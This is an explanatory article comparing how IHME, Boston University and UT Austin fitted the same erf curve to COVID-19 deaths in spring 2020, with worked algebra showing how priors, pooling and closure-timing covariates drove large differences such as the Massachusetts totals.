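# Comparing epidemic death forecasts that use the same curve but different priors and assumptions

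## Three COVID-19 death forecasts built on one curve

An epidemic death forecast estimates how many people a disease will kill in a place, and on which days. In the spring of 2020, hospitals and governments urgently wanted such forecasts for COVID-19 because the peak of the epidemic would determine how many beds, intensive-care places and ventilators they needed. Forecasters traditionally model transmission, using equations for how infected people infect others. Those equations need inputs such as the average number of people each patient infects, and in March 2020 nobody had good estimates of them. A cruder method leaves transmission out. The forecaster picks a curve that resembles the course of an outbreak, fits it to the deaths so far, and uses the rest of the curve to predict future deaths.

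Three American teams did this with the same curve. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research organisation at the University of Washington, published first, on 26 March. The university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked for the forecast, according to *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths* (Nautilus, 2020). IHME first forecast a US peak on 15 April, with 2,271 deaths and a shortage of 61,509 hospital beds that day, and 81,114 deaths by August. In IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts*, the institute's director, Christopher Murray, said these numbers assumed "continued and uninterrupted vigilance" from the public, hospitals and government. IHME revised the forecast every few days and added European countries in April.

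Robert Marsland and Pankaj Mehta, physicists at Boston University (BU), wanted to know whether the epidemic followed one common course in places with very different populations and policies, because IHME's curve fitted the data well and nobody had explained why. In *Data-driven modeling reveals a universal dynamic underlying the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), they fitted the curve to deaths up to 15 April in 79 places, 30 of them US states. They included only places with at least six days of data after deaths passed 50. They then compared their totals with IHME's.

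The third team, at the University of Texas at Austin (UT), built its model in response to IHME's. In *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US*, Woody, Tec and colleagues (2020) kept the curve but changed how the model handled errors in the death counts. They also used location records from mobile phones to measure how much people in each state actually stayed at home. They limited their projections to two or three weeks ahead, reasoning that a curve of this kind cannot follow an epidemic past its first wave.

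### The curve

Write D(t) for the number of deaths in a place up to day t. The erf curve, which takes its name from the error function of probability theory, is

D(t) = N · Φ((t − T)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals one half at z = 0. N is the final toll, the number of deaths at which the curve levels off. T is the peak date, when daily deaths are highest and half of the final toll has occurred. The width σ, in days, sets how fast daily deaths rise and fall.

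Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

d(t) = N/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(t − T)²/(2σ²))

This curve is a symmetric bell with a peak height of N/(σ√(2π)). If a state will lose 2,000 people (N) and the width (σ) is 10 days, about 80 people die on the peak day. Cumulative deaths reach 317 ten days before the peak, 1,000 at the peak and 1,683 ten days after it.

The curve's fall mirrors its rise, so a forecaster can fit it to data that contain only growth and still estimate the date of the peak and the total number of deaths. But early in an epidemic, many bell curves of very different sizes have almost the same left-hand side.

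*Appendix B*, the technical account of IHME's forecasting program, reports that IHME began with the logistic function, the more usual choice in epidemiology, and switched when the erf curve fitted better. Marsland and Mehta found the same difference in fit when they first looked at the data. They also ran a test that physicists call a data collapse. For each place, they divided deaths by the fitted N, measured time from the fitted T and divided it by the fitted σ. The rescaled curves for nearly all 79 places fell on top of one another.

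That is decent evidence that the shape reasonably describes deaths under social distancing, but weaker evidence for the forecasts. With three adjustable numbers per place, a good fit almost guarantees a good collapse, and data from places where deaths were still climbing in mid-April could test only the left half of the bell. IHME soon found that many peaks were wider than the bell, flat on top, or lopsided.

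### Three notations, one family

Each team wrote the curve in its own symbols, which makes the models look less alike than they are. IHME's version is

D(t) = (p/2) · (1 + (2/√π) ∫₀^{α(t−β)} e^{−τ²} dτ)

where β is the peak date and p is the level at which deaths per head of population settle, so that p times the population is N. The remaining parameter, α, plays the part of the width upside down. Matching the exponents of the two bells gives α²(t − β)² = (t − T)²/(2σ²), and therefore α = 1/(√2·σ). A large α means a narrow bell. Marsland and Mehta found widths of about 8 to 11 days almost everywhere, with Washington State the notable exception. In IHME's units that is an α of about 0.088 down to 0.064.

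The BU formula contains a trap for anyone who wants to reuse it. It reads

N(t) = N_max · [1/2 + erf((t − t_h)/(√2·σ))]

with t_h for the peak date and N_max for the final toll. The standard error function has the factor 2/√π in front of its integral and runs from −1 to 1. Marsland and Mehta define theirs with 1/√π, so it runs from −1/2 to 1/2, and with that definition the formula is exactly N·Φ((t − T)/σ). Someone who types it into ordinary software, where erf has its standard meaning, will get a curve that starts at minus half the final toll and ends at one and a half times it.

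Woody and colleagues start from daily deaths. Their expected number of deaths on day t is

λ(t) = κ · exp(−(ω/2)(t − μ)²)

so κ is the peak height, μ is the peak date and ω is 1/σ². Widths of 8 to 11 days correspond to an ω of about 0.0156 down to 0.0083, and the final toll is κ√(2π/ω). This form has a practical attraction. The logarithm of a bell is a parabola, β₀ + β₁t + β₂t², and a parabola is something that standard regression software for count data can fit directly. Completing the square recovers the curve's parameters: ω = −2β₂ and μ = −β₁/(2β₂).

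UT counts days from when a state's deaths reached 3 per 10 million residents, a threshold the team chose to stay comparable with IHME. BU reports its peaks as calendar dates.

All three forecasts start from the same bell-shaped curve, but only BU published results from it unmodified. UT lets the curve's three parameters change from day to day with people's movements, so a state's fitted line over several weeks need not look like a bell. Until 17 April, IHME fitted each place twice, once for the short term and once for the long term, and shifted gradually from the first fit to the second as the forecast went further out. It then averaged the results over three versions of its social distancing measure. From 17 April, in places with at least 18 days of data, it replaced the single bell with a weighted sum of 13 copies, their peaks spaced two days apart.

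### What each team assumed

The teams differed in the priors, pooling and covariates they used with the curve. A prior is what a model assumes about a parameter before it uses the region's own death data. It may be flat, favouring no value over another, or it may keep the parameter close to an expected value. Pooling means letting data from some regions influence the estimates for others. Forecasters can fit each region alone (no pooling), give all regions the same value (complete pooling), or do something in between (partial pooling). A covariate is an outside measurement, such as the timing of school closures, that the model uses to predict the curve's parameters.

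| | IHME (method before 17 April) | BU | UT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final toll N | Free for each place, within wide bounds | Free, flat prior | Follows from the peak height and width; UT does not project that far |
| Width σ | Free within bounds in the short-term fit; in the long-term fit, a prior on the product αβ | Free, flat prior | Drawn toward a value that the phone data and the other states suggest |
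| Peak date T | Predicted from the timing of closures, with a prior from places already past their peak | Free, flat prior | Drawn toward a value that the phone data and the other states suggest |
| Pooling | Partial: places past their peak, in several countries, inform all the others | None: 79 separate fits | Partial: US states only |
| Future | Existing closures stay, and missing ones follow within 7 days | Current policies continue | Distancing stays at its average over the last seven days of data |

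IHME's pool of places past their peak grew quickly, which matters when reading its early numbers. On 26 March, only Wuhan had passed its peak in daily deaths, so Wuhan alone determined the expected time from closures to peak, according to IHME's release notes, which Manchester Ink Link reprinted in *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*. IHME added seven places in Italy and Spain in early April. In the 10 April data, a computer search picked out 31 candidates among 107 locations, and IHME's experts kept 19.

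Accounts of IHME's method differ on one point. Marsland and Mehta write that IHME assumed a width similar to Wuhan's for every region. According to *Appendix B*, IHME used Wuhan to set the unit for measuring the timing of closures, which in turn affected the peak date. The prior on αβ constrained the width, but only in the long-term fits. The table follows the appendix because it is IHME's own description, though Marsland and Mehta may have been referring to IHME's original March paper.

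### Where the forecasts differed

The BU and IHME totals agreed for most countries and states. This agreement deserves some weight because the two teams treated everything except the curve so differently. Marsland and Mehta report large gaps in Sweden, the Netherlands, Georgia and Massachusetts, and mention Florida as a similar case.

For Massachusetts, the only example given in full, IHME forecast about 8,200 deaths (interval 1,680 to 25,347), with a peak on 5 May. BU forecast 1,993 deaths (interval 1,302 to 5,366), with a peak on 14 April. The central totals differ by a factor of about four and the peaks by three weeks.

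BU's peak date fell one day before the end of its data, so its fit implied that the worst was already over and half of the deaths had happened. IHME's peak date implied that the worst was still three weeks away. With a width anywhere between 8 and 11 days, BU's curve gives Massachusetts roughly 1,940 to 1,980 deaths by 5 May, when the epidemic would be nearly over. A single bell curve with IHME's total and peak date gives about 4,100 deaths by the same day, only half of its total.

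Even so, the intervals overlap a good deal. BU's central figure lies inside IHME's interval, near the bottom, while IHME's central figure lies well above the top of BU's. Taken at face value, BU's interval would rule out IHME's central figure, but Marsland and Mehta warn against reading it that way, since they call their own intervals lower bounds on the true uncertainty.

They suspect that the gap arose because IHME's model penalised Massachusetts heavily for somewhat looser distancing rules, and that the same holds for Florida. The structure of the two models makes this plausible, but they offer it only as a guess.

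Florida also shows that a bell curve's width can be calculated from its published peak and total. In the week before 13 April, IHME forecast that deaths in the state would peak on 23 April at 239 a day. The release of 13 April moved the peak to 6 May and cut it to 128 a day, yet raised the total to 4,747, as News4Jax reported in *Model shifts Florida coronavirus peak back to May* (2020). A bell curve with a lower peak and a higher total must be wider. Since the peak height is N/(σ√(2π)), the new figures imply a width of about 15 days, and the old ones a width below 8. IHME's published curve blends several fits, so these are only the widths that a single bell curve with the same peak and total would have. Still, 15 days is well outside the 8 to 11 that BU found nearly everywhere.

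UT's forecasts cannot be included in this comparison of totals because the team gave none. Its disagreement with IHME concerned the coming weeks. The university's Marc Airhart (2020) reported in *New Model Forecasts When States Likely to See Peak in COVID-19* that the peak might still be several weeks away for many states. On 17 April, IHME (2020) announced that national daily deaths might have peaked two days earlier, at 2,481. Both could be true, since New York and a few other large early outbreaks dominated the national count. But a governor in a state with a late epidemic would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two reports.

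### Which IHME forecast

IHME kept revising its forecasts, so each figure needs a date. According to NBC Boston's *When Will the Coronavirus Peak Hit Your State?* (2020), the institute forecast 1,782 deaths in Massachusetts in late March and later raised the figure to 8,219. The March figure is close to what BU found three weeks later, so IHME's own revisions account for most of the gap between the two teams in mid-April.

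Marsland and Mehta downloaded IHME's file on 16 April. The latest release before then, from 13 April, gave a US total of 68,841. Marsland and Mehta say both Massachusetts forecasts use data up to 15 April, but a 13 April release cannot have included the last two days, so IHME probably used slightly older counts.

On 17 April, one day after the download, IHME replaced the forecast. The new version added mobile-phone data on people's movements, counted six kinds of distancing measure instead of four, and lowered the forecast US death total to 60,308, with a range from 34,063 to 140,381. The BU preprint went online a week later, on 24 April, so the IHME forecast in its comparison was already out of date.

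Some countries' forecasts were more out of date than others. The Swedish figures come from a weak source, Boone County Watchdog's *World Projections from University of Washington Study* (2020), a local blog that copied IHME's totals by hand. Its dates for the US total do not match IHME's own, so the exact days are uncertain. The blog gives Sweden's forecast total as 18,322 deaths on 13 April and 5,890 after the revision, a fall of two-thirds. The United Kingdom's forecast rose from 23,791 to 37,521 over the same days.

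IHME's forecast of total deaths in Sweden had also climbed steeply before it fell. In its first European forecasts, in early April, IHME had expected 4,182 deaths there. Its highest and lowest forecasts for Sweden, made within about two weeks using the same basic curve, differed by a factor of more than four, slightly more than the IHME and BU forecasts for Massachusetts did.

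## How much the death counts alone can settle

Two forecasts that use the same curve may disagree because one fits the recorded deaths badly. If both fit well, the difference comes from the forecasters' assumptions. A little algebra shows which case to expect at a given stage of an epidemic, and a simple refit shows which has happened in a particular place.

### Level, growth and bend

The parabola that Woody and colleagues used for the logarithm of daily deaths also shows what early deaths can reveal. Let t = 0 be the last day of data, λ₀ the curve's daily deaths on that day, and g the rate at which the logarithm of daily deaths is then rising. (A g of 0.15 means that deaths grow by about 16% a day.) Then

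log d(t) = log λ₀ + g·t − t²/(2σ²)

The three terms are the level, the growth and the bend. The slope of the parabola is g − t/σ², so the growth rate falls by 1/σ² every day. It reaches zero, and deaths peak, after

T = gσ²

days. Putting that day into the equation gives the peak daily deaths,

P = λ₀ · exp(g²σ²/2)

and the final toll is the whole area under the bell, including the deaths already recorded:

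N = P · σ√(2π)

A forecaster can estimate λ₀ and g by fitting a straight line to the last week or two of counts on a log scale. The width is much harder to estimate because it can only be inferred from the bend in the log counts, which is tiny close to the present. Yet all three results depend on the width, and the formulas for the peak height and the final toll have its square in an exponent.

For a region with 50 deaths a day and a g of 0.15, the table shows the past and future of the epidemic at three widths. Two are the ends of the range that BU found nearly everywhere, and the third is slightly beyond it.

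| Width σ (days) | Daily deaths a week ago | Deaths so far | Days until the peak | Peak daily deaths | Final toll N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 237 | 10 | 103 | 2,060 |
| 11 | 14 | 266 | 18 | 195 | 5,380 |
| 14 | 15 | 284 | 29 | 454 | 15,900 |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly eight, but the daily counts of a week ago differ by only three deaths. Chance alone would move a count of 14 by about four in either direction. The three histories would be even harder to tell apart in a real fit than the table suggests, because the fit could adjust the level and growth rate slightly to suit each width. The curves soon separate, though, giving 97, 117 and 126 deaths a day one week from now, and 88, 182 and 248 two weeks from now.

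By these formulas, a 1% error in the width changes the final toll by about 1 + (T/σ)² per cent, which is 3.7% in the middle row. The data determine the growth rate g comparatively well, but an error of 0.01 in it still changes the toll by roughly 1% for every day left until the peak, or almost a fifth here.

Suppose that daily counts scatter around the parabola by about 30%, independently from day to day, and that the true width is 11 days. The error in 1/σ² from the standard least-squares formula is then inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 2.5. With 14 days of data, the 95% interval still includes exponential growth without a peak. With 21 days it covers widths from about 8 to 49 days, and with 28 days from about 9 to 15. Real records give wider intervals, because early counts are small and therefore noisier, and many places report fewer deaths at weekends.

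*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the erf curve shares this weakness with S-shaped curves generally. Early data carry plenty of information about growth but almost none about what eventually stops it. Three noise-free values are enough to fix a three-parameter curve if its formula is exactly right, but the forecaster is then relying on the formula for how the epidemic ends. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their final level and then slow down. Even with perfect data from the exponential phase, a forecaster could not tell whether a curve in this family has a high or low final level.

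### BU's test on Italy

Marsland and Mehta examined the problem using data from Italy, where the first wave of deaths was nearly complete by 15 April. They estimated the peak date from the full record, cut the record off 15, 13, 10 and 5 days before the peak, and refitted the curve each time with flat priors.

Marsland and Mehta's fit to the data up to 12 March, 15 days before the peak, gave almost no information about the peak date or the final toll. Deaths were still growing exponentially, and the data were compatible with growth that never stopped. Once growth slowed from an exponential to a power law, with deaths proportional to a power of the elapsed time, the interval for the final toll became finite but stayed very wide, spanning more than 15,000 deaths 10 days before the peak. By the last few days before the peak, the uncertainty had shrunk to a small fraction of the predicted total.

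As the formulas above show, the change was so abrupt because the longer record measured the bend far better and the final toll depended less on it. With a width of 10 days, a 1% error in the width changes the final toll by about 3.3% when the peak is 15 days away, by 2% at 10 days and by 1.25% at 5 days. At the peak, a forecaster who assumes the bell is symmetric can estimate the final toll by doubling the deaths so far.

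The Italian result depends heavily on that trust. Its intervals are calculated assuming that the erf curve is correct and that errors in successive cumulative counts are independent, although each day's total includes the previous day's. Woody and colleagues criticise IHME for also assuming independence, which makes intervals too narrow.

A second test on Italian data suggests how much the fixed shape contributes. *Nowcasting COVID-19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* (2020) uses the Richards curve, an S-shaped curve whose rise and fall need not mirror each other, and fits it to daily counts instead of cumulative ones. The interval for the date of the peak in deaths was 37 days wide ten days before the peak, 25 days wide five days before, and still 21 days wide the day before. The central estimates missed the date by only one to four days, but a forecaster could not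 have known this in real time. For the peak in confirmed cases, the central estimate was off by 20 days when made ten days ahead and by 17 days when made five days ahead.

So "a few days before the peak" is the best case for a forecaster who is sure the curve is bell-shaped. Nobody knows at the time that the peak is a few days away, and the only available sign is the width of the interval.

### The ridge of equally good fits

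Marsland and Mehta found that when the intervals were wide, nearly all the uncertainty lay in one combination of the three parameters N, σ and T. In most of their regions, that combination was at least ten times as uncertain as any other independent combination. Physicists call such a combination a "sloppy mode". On a plot of the final toll against the width, the good fits form a long, narrow ridge.

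The ridge follows from the parabola. The data fix λ₀ and g fairly well, and given those two values, each width σ determines the peak date, gσ², and the final toll, λ₀·exp(g²σ²/2)·σ√(2π). All three parameters therefore change together along the ridge, where a wider bell peaks later and gives a higher final toll. The three rows of the table above are points on one ridge. A prior on any one of the parameters is therefore enough to determine the whole forecast.

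Marsland and Mehta used this to simplify their intervals. They stepped through values of σ, found the best N and T for each, and recorded how well the resulting curve fitted. They kept the range of σ that held 95% of the probability and took the limits for N and T from its two ends. This shortcut fails for many places with fewer than 500 deaths, where the uncertainty also spread in a second direction and some of the published error bars do not pass through the best fit.

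Transmission models have ridges too, so a forecaster who distrusts curve fitting can't avoid the problem by using one instead. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in which people pass from susceptible to infected to removed, with infection rate β and removal rate γ. The early growth rate in such a model is β − γ. They generated 1,000 noisy records that ran until about the peak of infections, by which time the disease had infected more than half the population, and estimated β and γ from each. The estimates fell along a thin line on which β − γ hardly changed. The ratio β/γ, which is the number of people each patient infects at the start, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, although the true value was 3.

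### Checking whether both forecasts lie on the ridge

This suggests a check that takes an afternoon. An analyst can fit the erf curve to the region's deaths with flat priors, then fix σ at each value from, say, 5 to 25 days and refit N and T each time. The next step is to plot the final toll against the peak date, mark the stretch where the fit is nearly as good as the best one, and add both published forecasts. If both lie on the marked stretch, they fit the deaths about equally well, and the disagreement comes from priors or other assumptions. If one lies well off it, that forecast fits the recent deaths worse. It may have used older counts, its prior may have outweighed the data, or its published curve may not be a single bell.

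The published numbers allow a rough version of the check for Massachusetts. BU's forecast predicted 1,993 total deaths and a peak on 14 April. For any width between 8 and 11 days, its curve implies about 1,070 to 1,100 deaths by 15 April. A single bell curve with IHME's total of 8,200 deaths and its 5 May peak reaches the same count by that date only if its width is about 18 days.

| | Bell with BU's total and peak date (σ of 8 to 11) | Bell with IHME's total and peak date (σ of 18) |
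|---|---|---|
| Deaths by 15 April | 1,070 to 1,100 | 1,090 |
| Daily deaths, 8 April | 62 to 75 | 59 |
| Daily deaths, 15 April | 72 to 99 | 98 |
| Daily deaths, 22 April | 55 to 60 | 140 |

Up to 15 April, the two bell curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart using a week of noisy state reports. On that last day, though, daily deaths are growing by about 6% a day on IHME's curve and falling slightly on BU's. A week later, the curves differ by a factor of more than two. The comparison is only approximate, because IHME's published curve was not a single bell, and IHME's total lies beyond the end of the range that fits well by BU's calculation. Still, the recorded deaths did not rule out a long epidemic nearly as firmly as BU's peak date might suggest.

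The width of BU's interval supports the same conclusion. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how tightly data constrain a parameter. It is the base-10 logarithm of the interval's upper limit divided by its lower limit, so a value of 1 means that the upper limit is ten times the lower. For BU's Massachusetts toll the value is 0.61, a factor of about four. That is wide for a state that has supposedly passed its peak, where the Italian test would suggest a narrow interval. The paper also warns that a narrow interval may not contain the true value as often as it should.

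BU's figure also calls for caution because its curve for Massachusetts may have been fitted too early. Sandberg and colleagues observe that when forecasters fit S-shaped curves too early, the estimated turning point tends to fall near the last day of data and the estimated total near twice the current count. BU's fit puts the peak one day before the data end and the total at 1.8 to 1.9 times the deaths so far. A state that really was at its peak would produce the same fit, so these features alone don't show that the curve was fitted too early. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such a total as a lower bound, at least where there is no reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

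### How early anyone has predicted a peak

Work since April 2020 mostly supports BU's pessimism. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much an analyst can expect to learn about eight summary numbers of an epidemic from data on how many people are infected. By the time of the peak, the true peak date and height had on average become more than 20 times as probable as before the analyst saw any data, but the final size often remained poorly determined. Seeing the peak seems to nearly determine the total in an erf fit, where the final size follows from the peak height and the width, but not in a transmission model.

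Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, are even more pessimistic. They fitted a transmission model with lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and obtained only a 26% probability that active cases would peak under the existing measures. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the outcome does not show that the 26% was wrong. In their model, a lockdown always slows growth at first, and afterwards the epidemic may either shrink or settle into slower exponential growth. The early slowdown looks much the same in both cases. The erf curve excludes continued growth because its daily deaths always peak and then fall. Castro and colleagues also found that the range of possible outcomes stayed wide even when they fitted the model to noise-free data it had generated, so better death reporting would have helped only to a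 limited extent.

Older outbreaks show the same pattern. In *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, the predicted peak fell more than a hundredfold between the week 15 and week 18 forecasts, and the forecasts became good only at the peak. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimated final size of the Zika epidemic in Brazil stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

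Forecasts still had trouble predicting the peak later in the pandemic. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2024) examined forecasts of hospital use, including IHME's, for the American wave of late 2020. Some forecasts had no peak. The rest put the peak too early about as often as too late and tended to make it too small, with typical errors in its size of around 50%. The direction of the error also varies between settings. When *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* tested its model on clusters of an animal outbreak, six of the 12 forecasts were too high, and five of those six predicted the peak too late. Sandberg and colleagues' rule about early peaks therefore applies to fitted S-curves but not to every model.

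Forecasts do better for diseases with data from earlier seasons. In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, forecasts for Hong Kong placed the peak within one week of its actual date 78% of the time when made one week ahead and 57% of the time when made four weeks ahead. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) combined data from earlier seasons with a transmission model for hospitals in Santiago, Chile, and gave useful peak dates at least two weeks ahead. Even with the earlier data, the size of the peak became predictable only after growth had started to slow.

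A previous wave of the same epidemic can also help. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds a parameter to ordinary statistical forecasts that bends them downward as cases accumulate, and estimates it from past forecast errors. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the estimate stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the parameter did not improve forecasts of the first peak, but it did improve forecasts of the second. On real COVID-19 hospital admissions, it cut the average error during the first Omicron wave by about a fifth.

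In the spring of 2020, American states had no earlier wave to learn from. The nearest substitute was the experience of places the virus had reached sooner.

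## What the priors add to each forecast

How far a prior moves a forecast depends on how certain it is compared with the region's own data.

### Weighing a prior against the data

Suppose that a region's own deaths suggest a width of 8 days with a standard error of 2 days, and that experience elsewhere suggests 11 days with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normal distributions, Bayes' rule combines them into a weighted average:

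σ = (8/2² + 11/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 10.4 days

The weight of each estimate is its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. Here the prior has four times the precision of the data, so it gets 80% of the weight. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.9 days.

As the record grows, the standard error of the region's own estimate might shrink to 0.5 days. That estimate then has a precision of 4, compared with 1 for the prior, and the combined width falls to 8.6 days.

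These shifts in width change the final toll by a much larger proportion. In the earlier example of a region with 50 deaths a day, a width of 8 days gave a toll of 2,060. A width of 8.6 days gives 2,480, and a width of 10.4 days gives 4,400, so with the shorter record the prior more than doubles the forecast.

### How IHME scored closures

IHME predicted each place's peak date from a covariate, a score for how late the place had closed. It put a prior on the coefficient that converts this score into a date.

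*Appendix B* describes the score. IHME counted the days after a place's deaths passed 0.31 per million, giving less weight to days when some distancing measures already applied. Until 17 April it tracked four measures: closed schools, closed non-essential businesses, stay-at-home rules and severe travel limits. Nobody knew how much each measure mattered, so IHME used three versions of the score that weighted these days differently, and averaged their results.

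| Measures in force that day | Weighting A | Weighting B | Weighting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Two | 0.334 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Three or four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IHME then combined this count with 21 days, the typical time from closure to peak, and divided by Wuhan's value so that Wuhan scored 1. Appendix B does not specify how the two were combined, but adding them is the natural reading. If so, a state that stays at two measures for ten days before adding a third gets a total of 24.3, 26.7 or 31 days, depending on the weighting. The choice of weights alone can move the expected peak by almost a week.

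On 17 April IHME switched to weights based on mobile-phone data, estimating how much each measure had reduced people's movements. A day without a stay-at-home order counted as 0.08 of a day using Google's data, 0.21 using Descartes Labs' and 0.28 using SafeGraph's. School closures had the largest weight using Google's data.

### IHME's priors on the curve

The peak date β, in days after the death threshold, is the closure score multiplied by a number γ. Because Wuhan scores 1, γ is the peak date IHME expected for a place that closed as promptly as Wuhan. IHME estimated γ jointly for places already past their peak, then used the average and spread of the results to set a normal prior for every other place.

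This prior influenced the long-term fits far more than the short-term ones. In the joint fit behind the short-term forecasts, each place's γ could vary around the common value with a standard deviation of 10 days. For the long-term forecasts, the standard deviation was between 0.1 and 1 day.

IHME also used formulas to set the assumed error in the death data. Twenty days after the threshold, the short-term formula gives an error of 0.25% in cumulative deaths, and the long-term formula gives 4.8%. With an error as small as 0.25%, almost no prior could change the fit. So the forecast for the next few days mostly followed the region's own deaths, while the forecast of the final toll, which relied on the long-term fit, depended heavily on the priors.

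IHME also set hard limits on the parameters, but these had little effect. The final death rate had to lie between 0.31 and about 2,480 per million. For Massachusetts, with 7 million people, that allows anywhere from 2 to roughly 17,400 deaths. The limit on α ruled out only widths below 0.7 days. The top of IHME's interval for Massachusetts, 25,347 deaths, is above the death limit, which was possible because IHME built its intervals by adding the size of past forecasting errors to the fitted curve.

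The prior on the product αβ mattered much more. In the long-term fits IHME gave it a normal distribution centred on exp(0.7), or about 2.01, a value it estimated from how steeply daily deaths were rising 14 days after the threshold in places with plenty of data. Since α = 1/(√2·σ), a product of 2.01 means

β ≈ 2.85 · σ

The bell therefore peaks about 2.85 widths after the threshold day, so when IHME expects a later peak, it also expects a wider bell. The prior is fairly tight. *Appendix B* gives its spread as 0.1. If that is a standard deviation, the ratio of β to σ lies roughly between 2.6 and 3.1. If it is a variance, as the appendix's general notation suggests, the range is about 2.0 to 3.7.

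This may also help explain why Marsland and Mehta wrote that IHME gave every region a width like Wuhan's. Under this prior, a place that closed as promptly as Wuhan gets a similar width, but one that closed later gets a wider one.

### Why a later peak means more deaths

For a given number of deaths so far, a later peak means a smaller share of the final toll has already happened. If a region has 1,000 deaths and a width of 10 days, a peak today implies a toll of 2,000, and a peak a week from now implies about 4,130. IHME's prior on αβ also makes the width grow as the peak moves later. The table shows the effect for a place that passed the threshold 20 days ago and has now had 1,000 deaths.

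| Assumed peak (days after threshold) | Width σ (days) | Deaths a week ago | Daily deaths now | Final toll N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 | 319 | 114 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 8.8 | 302 | 136 | 3,510 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 311 | 141 | 5,840 |
| 35 | 12.3 | 330 | 139 | 9,000 |

Curves that peak on day 25 and day 35 fit recent deaths almost equally well, yet their final tolls differ by a factor of 2.6. The earliest counts would distinguish them better, because the curves imply between 8 and 20 deaths on the threshold day. But counts that small are noisy, and IHME's error formulas gave them little weight.

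IHME's April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), reports that the model "suggests" the timing of distancing mandates critically affects peak demand and cumulative deaths. The model was almost bound to produce this result, because it used closure timing to set the expected peak date, and a later peak raises projected deaths whether or not closures work. The evidence for the link was the relationship between closure timing and peak date in the 13 places in the paper that were already past their peak.

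Marsland and Mehta looked for such a link in their own fits by comparing each country's predicted deaths with Oxford's score for the strictness of its government's measures. They saw no obvious relationship, even when they used deaths per capita. This is weak evidence against IHME's covariate, because every country in the comparison had adopted some distancing and countries counted deaths in different ways. However, the effect was not large enough to stand out from those differences.

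### What flat and weak priors assume

BU's flat priors and separate fits prevent other places from influencing each forecast, but a flat prior is still an assumption, because a prior that is flat for one version of a parameter may not be flat for another. BU calculates its intervals by treating all widths σ as equally plausible beforehand. If the team had instead treated all values of 1/σ², the curvature of the log counts, as equally plausible, a width of 8 days would have started out eight times as plausible as a width of 16 days. This would not change the best-fitting curve, but it would change the interval, most of all when the data are weak, because wide bells with huge death tolls then fit almost as well as narrow ones.

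UT used weak priors, which ruled out only extreme values, for the average curve and for the effect of people's movements on it. The model pulled each state's curve toward the average by an amount estimated from all the states' data. The team also tried stronger priors based on daily death rates in Europe, but they barely changed how the model fitted the data.

That result is only partly reassuring, because curves that fit past deaths equally well can predict very different numbers of future deaths. A prior can therefore change the forecast without changing the fit. Comparing forecasts made with and without the European priors would have been a better test. UT also limits its forecasts to two to three weeks ahead, which gives the priors less influence than they would have over a whole epidemic.

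Even over two weeks, the models could disagree widely. Airhart reported that for 30 April, UT forecast 75 deaths in Illinois against IHME's 2, and 134 in Pennsylvania against IHME's 35. The article attributes the differences to UT's movement data. That data may well have contributed, but UT also used different priors, informed by data from different places, and nobody separated the effects.

### Did IHME penalise Massachusetts?

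Marsland and Mehta suspected that IHME had penalised Massachusetts for its looser distancing rules, which is consistent with the rules in place. According to NPR (2020), the state had closed schools and non-essential businesses, but its governor, Charlie Baker, had advised residents to stay at home and refused to order it, although IHME's model assumed that an order would follow within a week.

By mid-April, the penalty could affect the forecast only through the peak date. IHME's March model also included a version in which closure timing directly predicted the final death rate, but the institute dropped it on 5 April because it predicted poorly, according to the release notes in Manchester Ink Link.

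The documented method allows a rough estimate of the penalty. Massachusetts passed 0.31 deaths per million, or about two deaths, around 21 March. Suppose two measures applied from then on, and IHME made its forecast on 15 April, expecting a stay-at-home order on 22 April. Suppose also that γ does not change the 21 days and αβ is at the centre of its prior. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases in MA* (2020) gives 1,108 deaths by 15 April, which sets the height of the curve.

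| Case | Expected peak | Final toll N |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order from the start | 11 April | 1,570 |
| No order, weighting A | 22 April | 4,050 |
| No order, weighting B | 29 April | 7,350 |
| No order, weighting C | 13 May | 16,700 |

The average of the three tolls without an order is about 9,400, not far from IHME's 8,219. The toll with an early order is close to BU's 1,993. A penalty of this kind is therefore large enough to explain the whole gap between the two forecasts.

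But the calculation leaves out the short-term fits and the effect of the state's own data on γ, so it is not a refit of IHME's model, and the close match is partly luck. If γ were a tenth lower, as it would be with a pool of places that peaked sooner after closing, the three tolls would fall to about 3,100, 5,500 and 12,600. The calculation also depends on how IHME classified Baker's advice. *Appendix B* lists "stay-at-home recommendations" among the measures, and if IHME counted the advice as one, the penalty nearly disappears.

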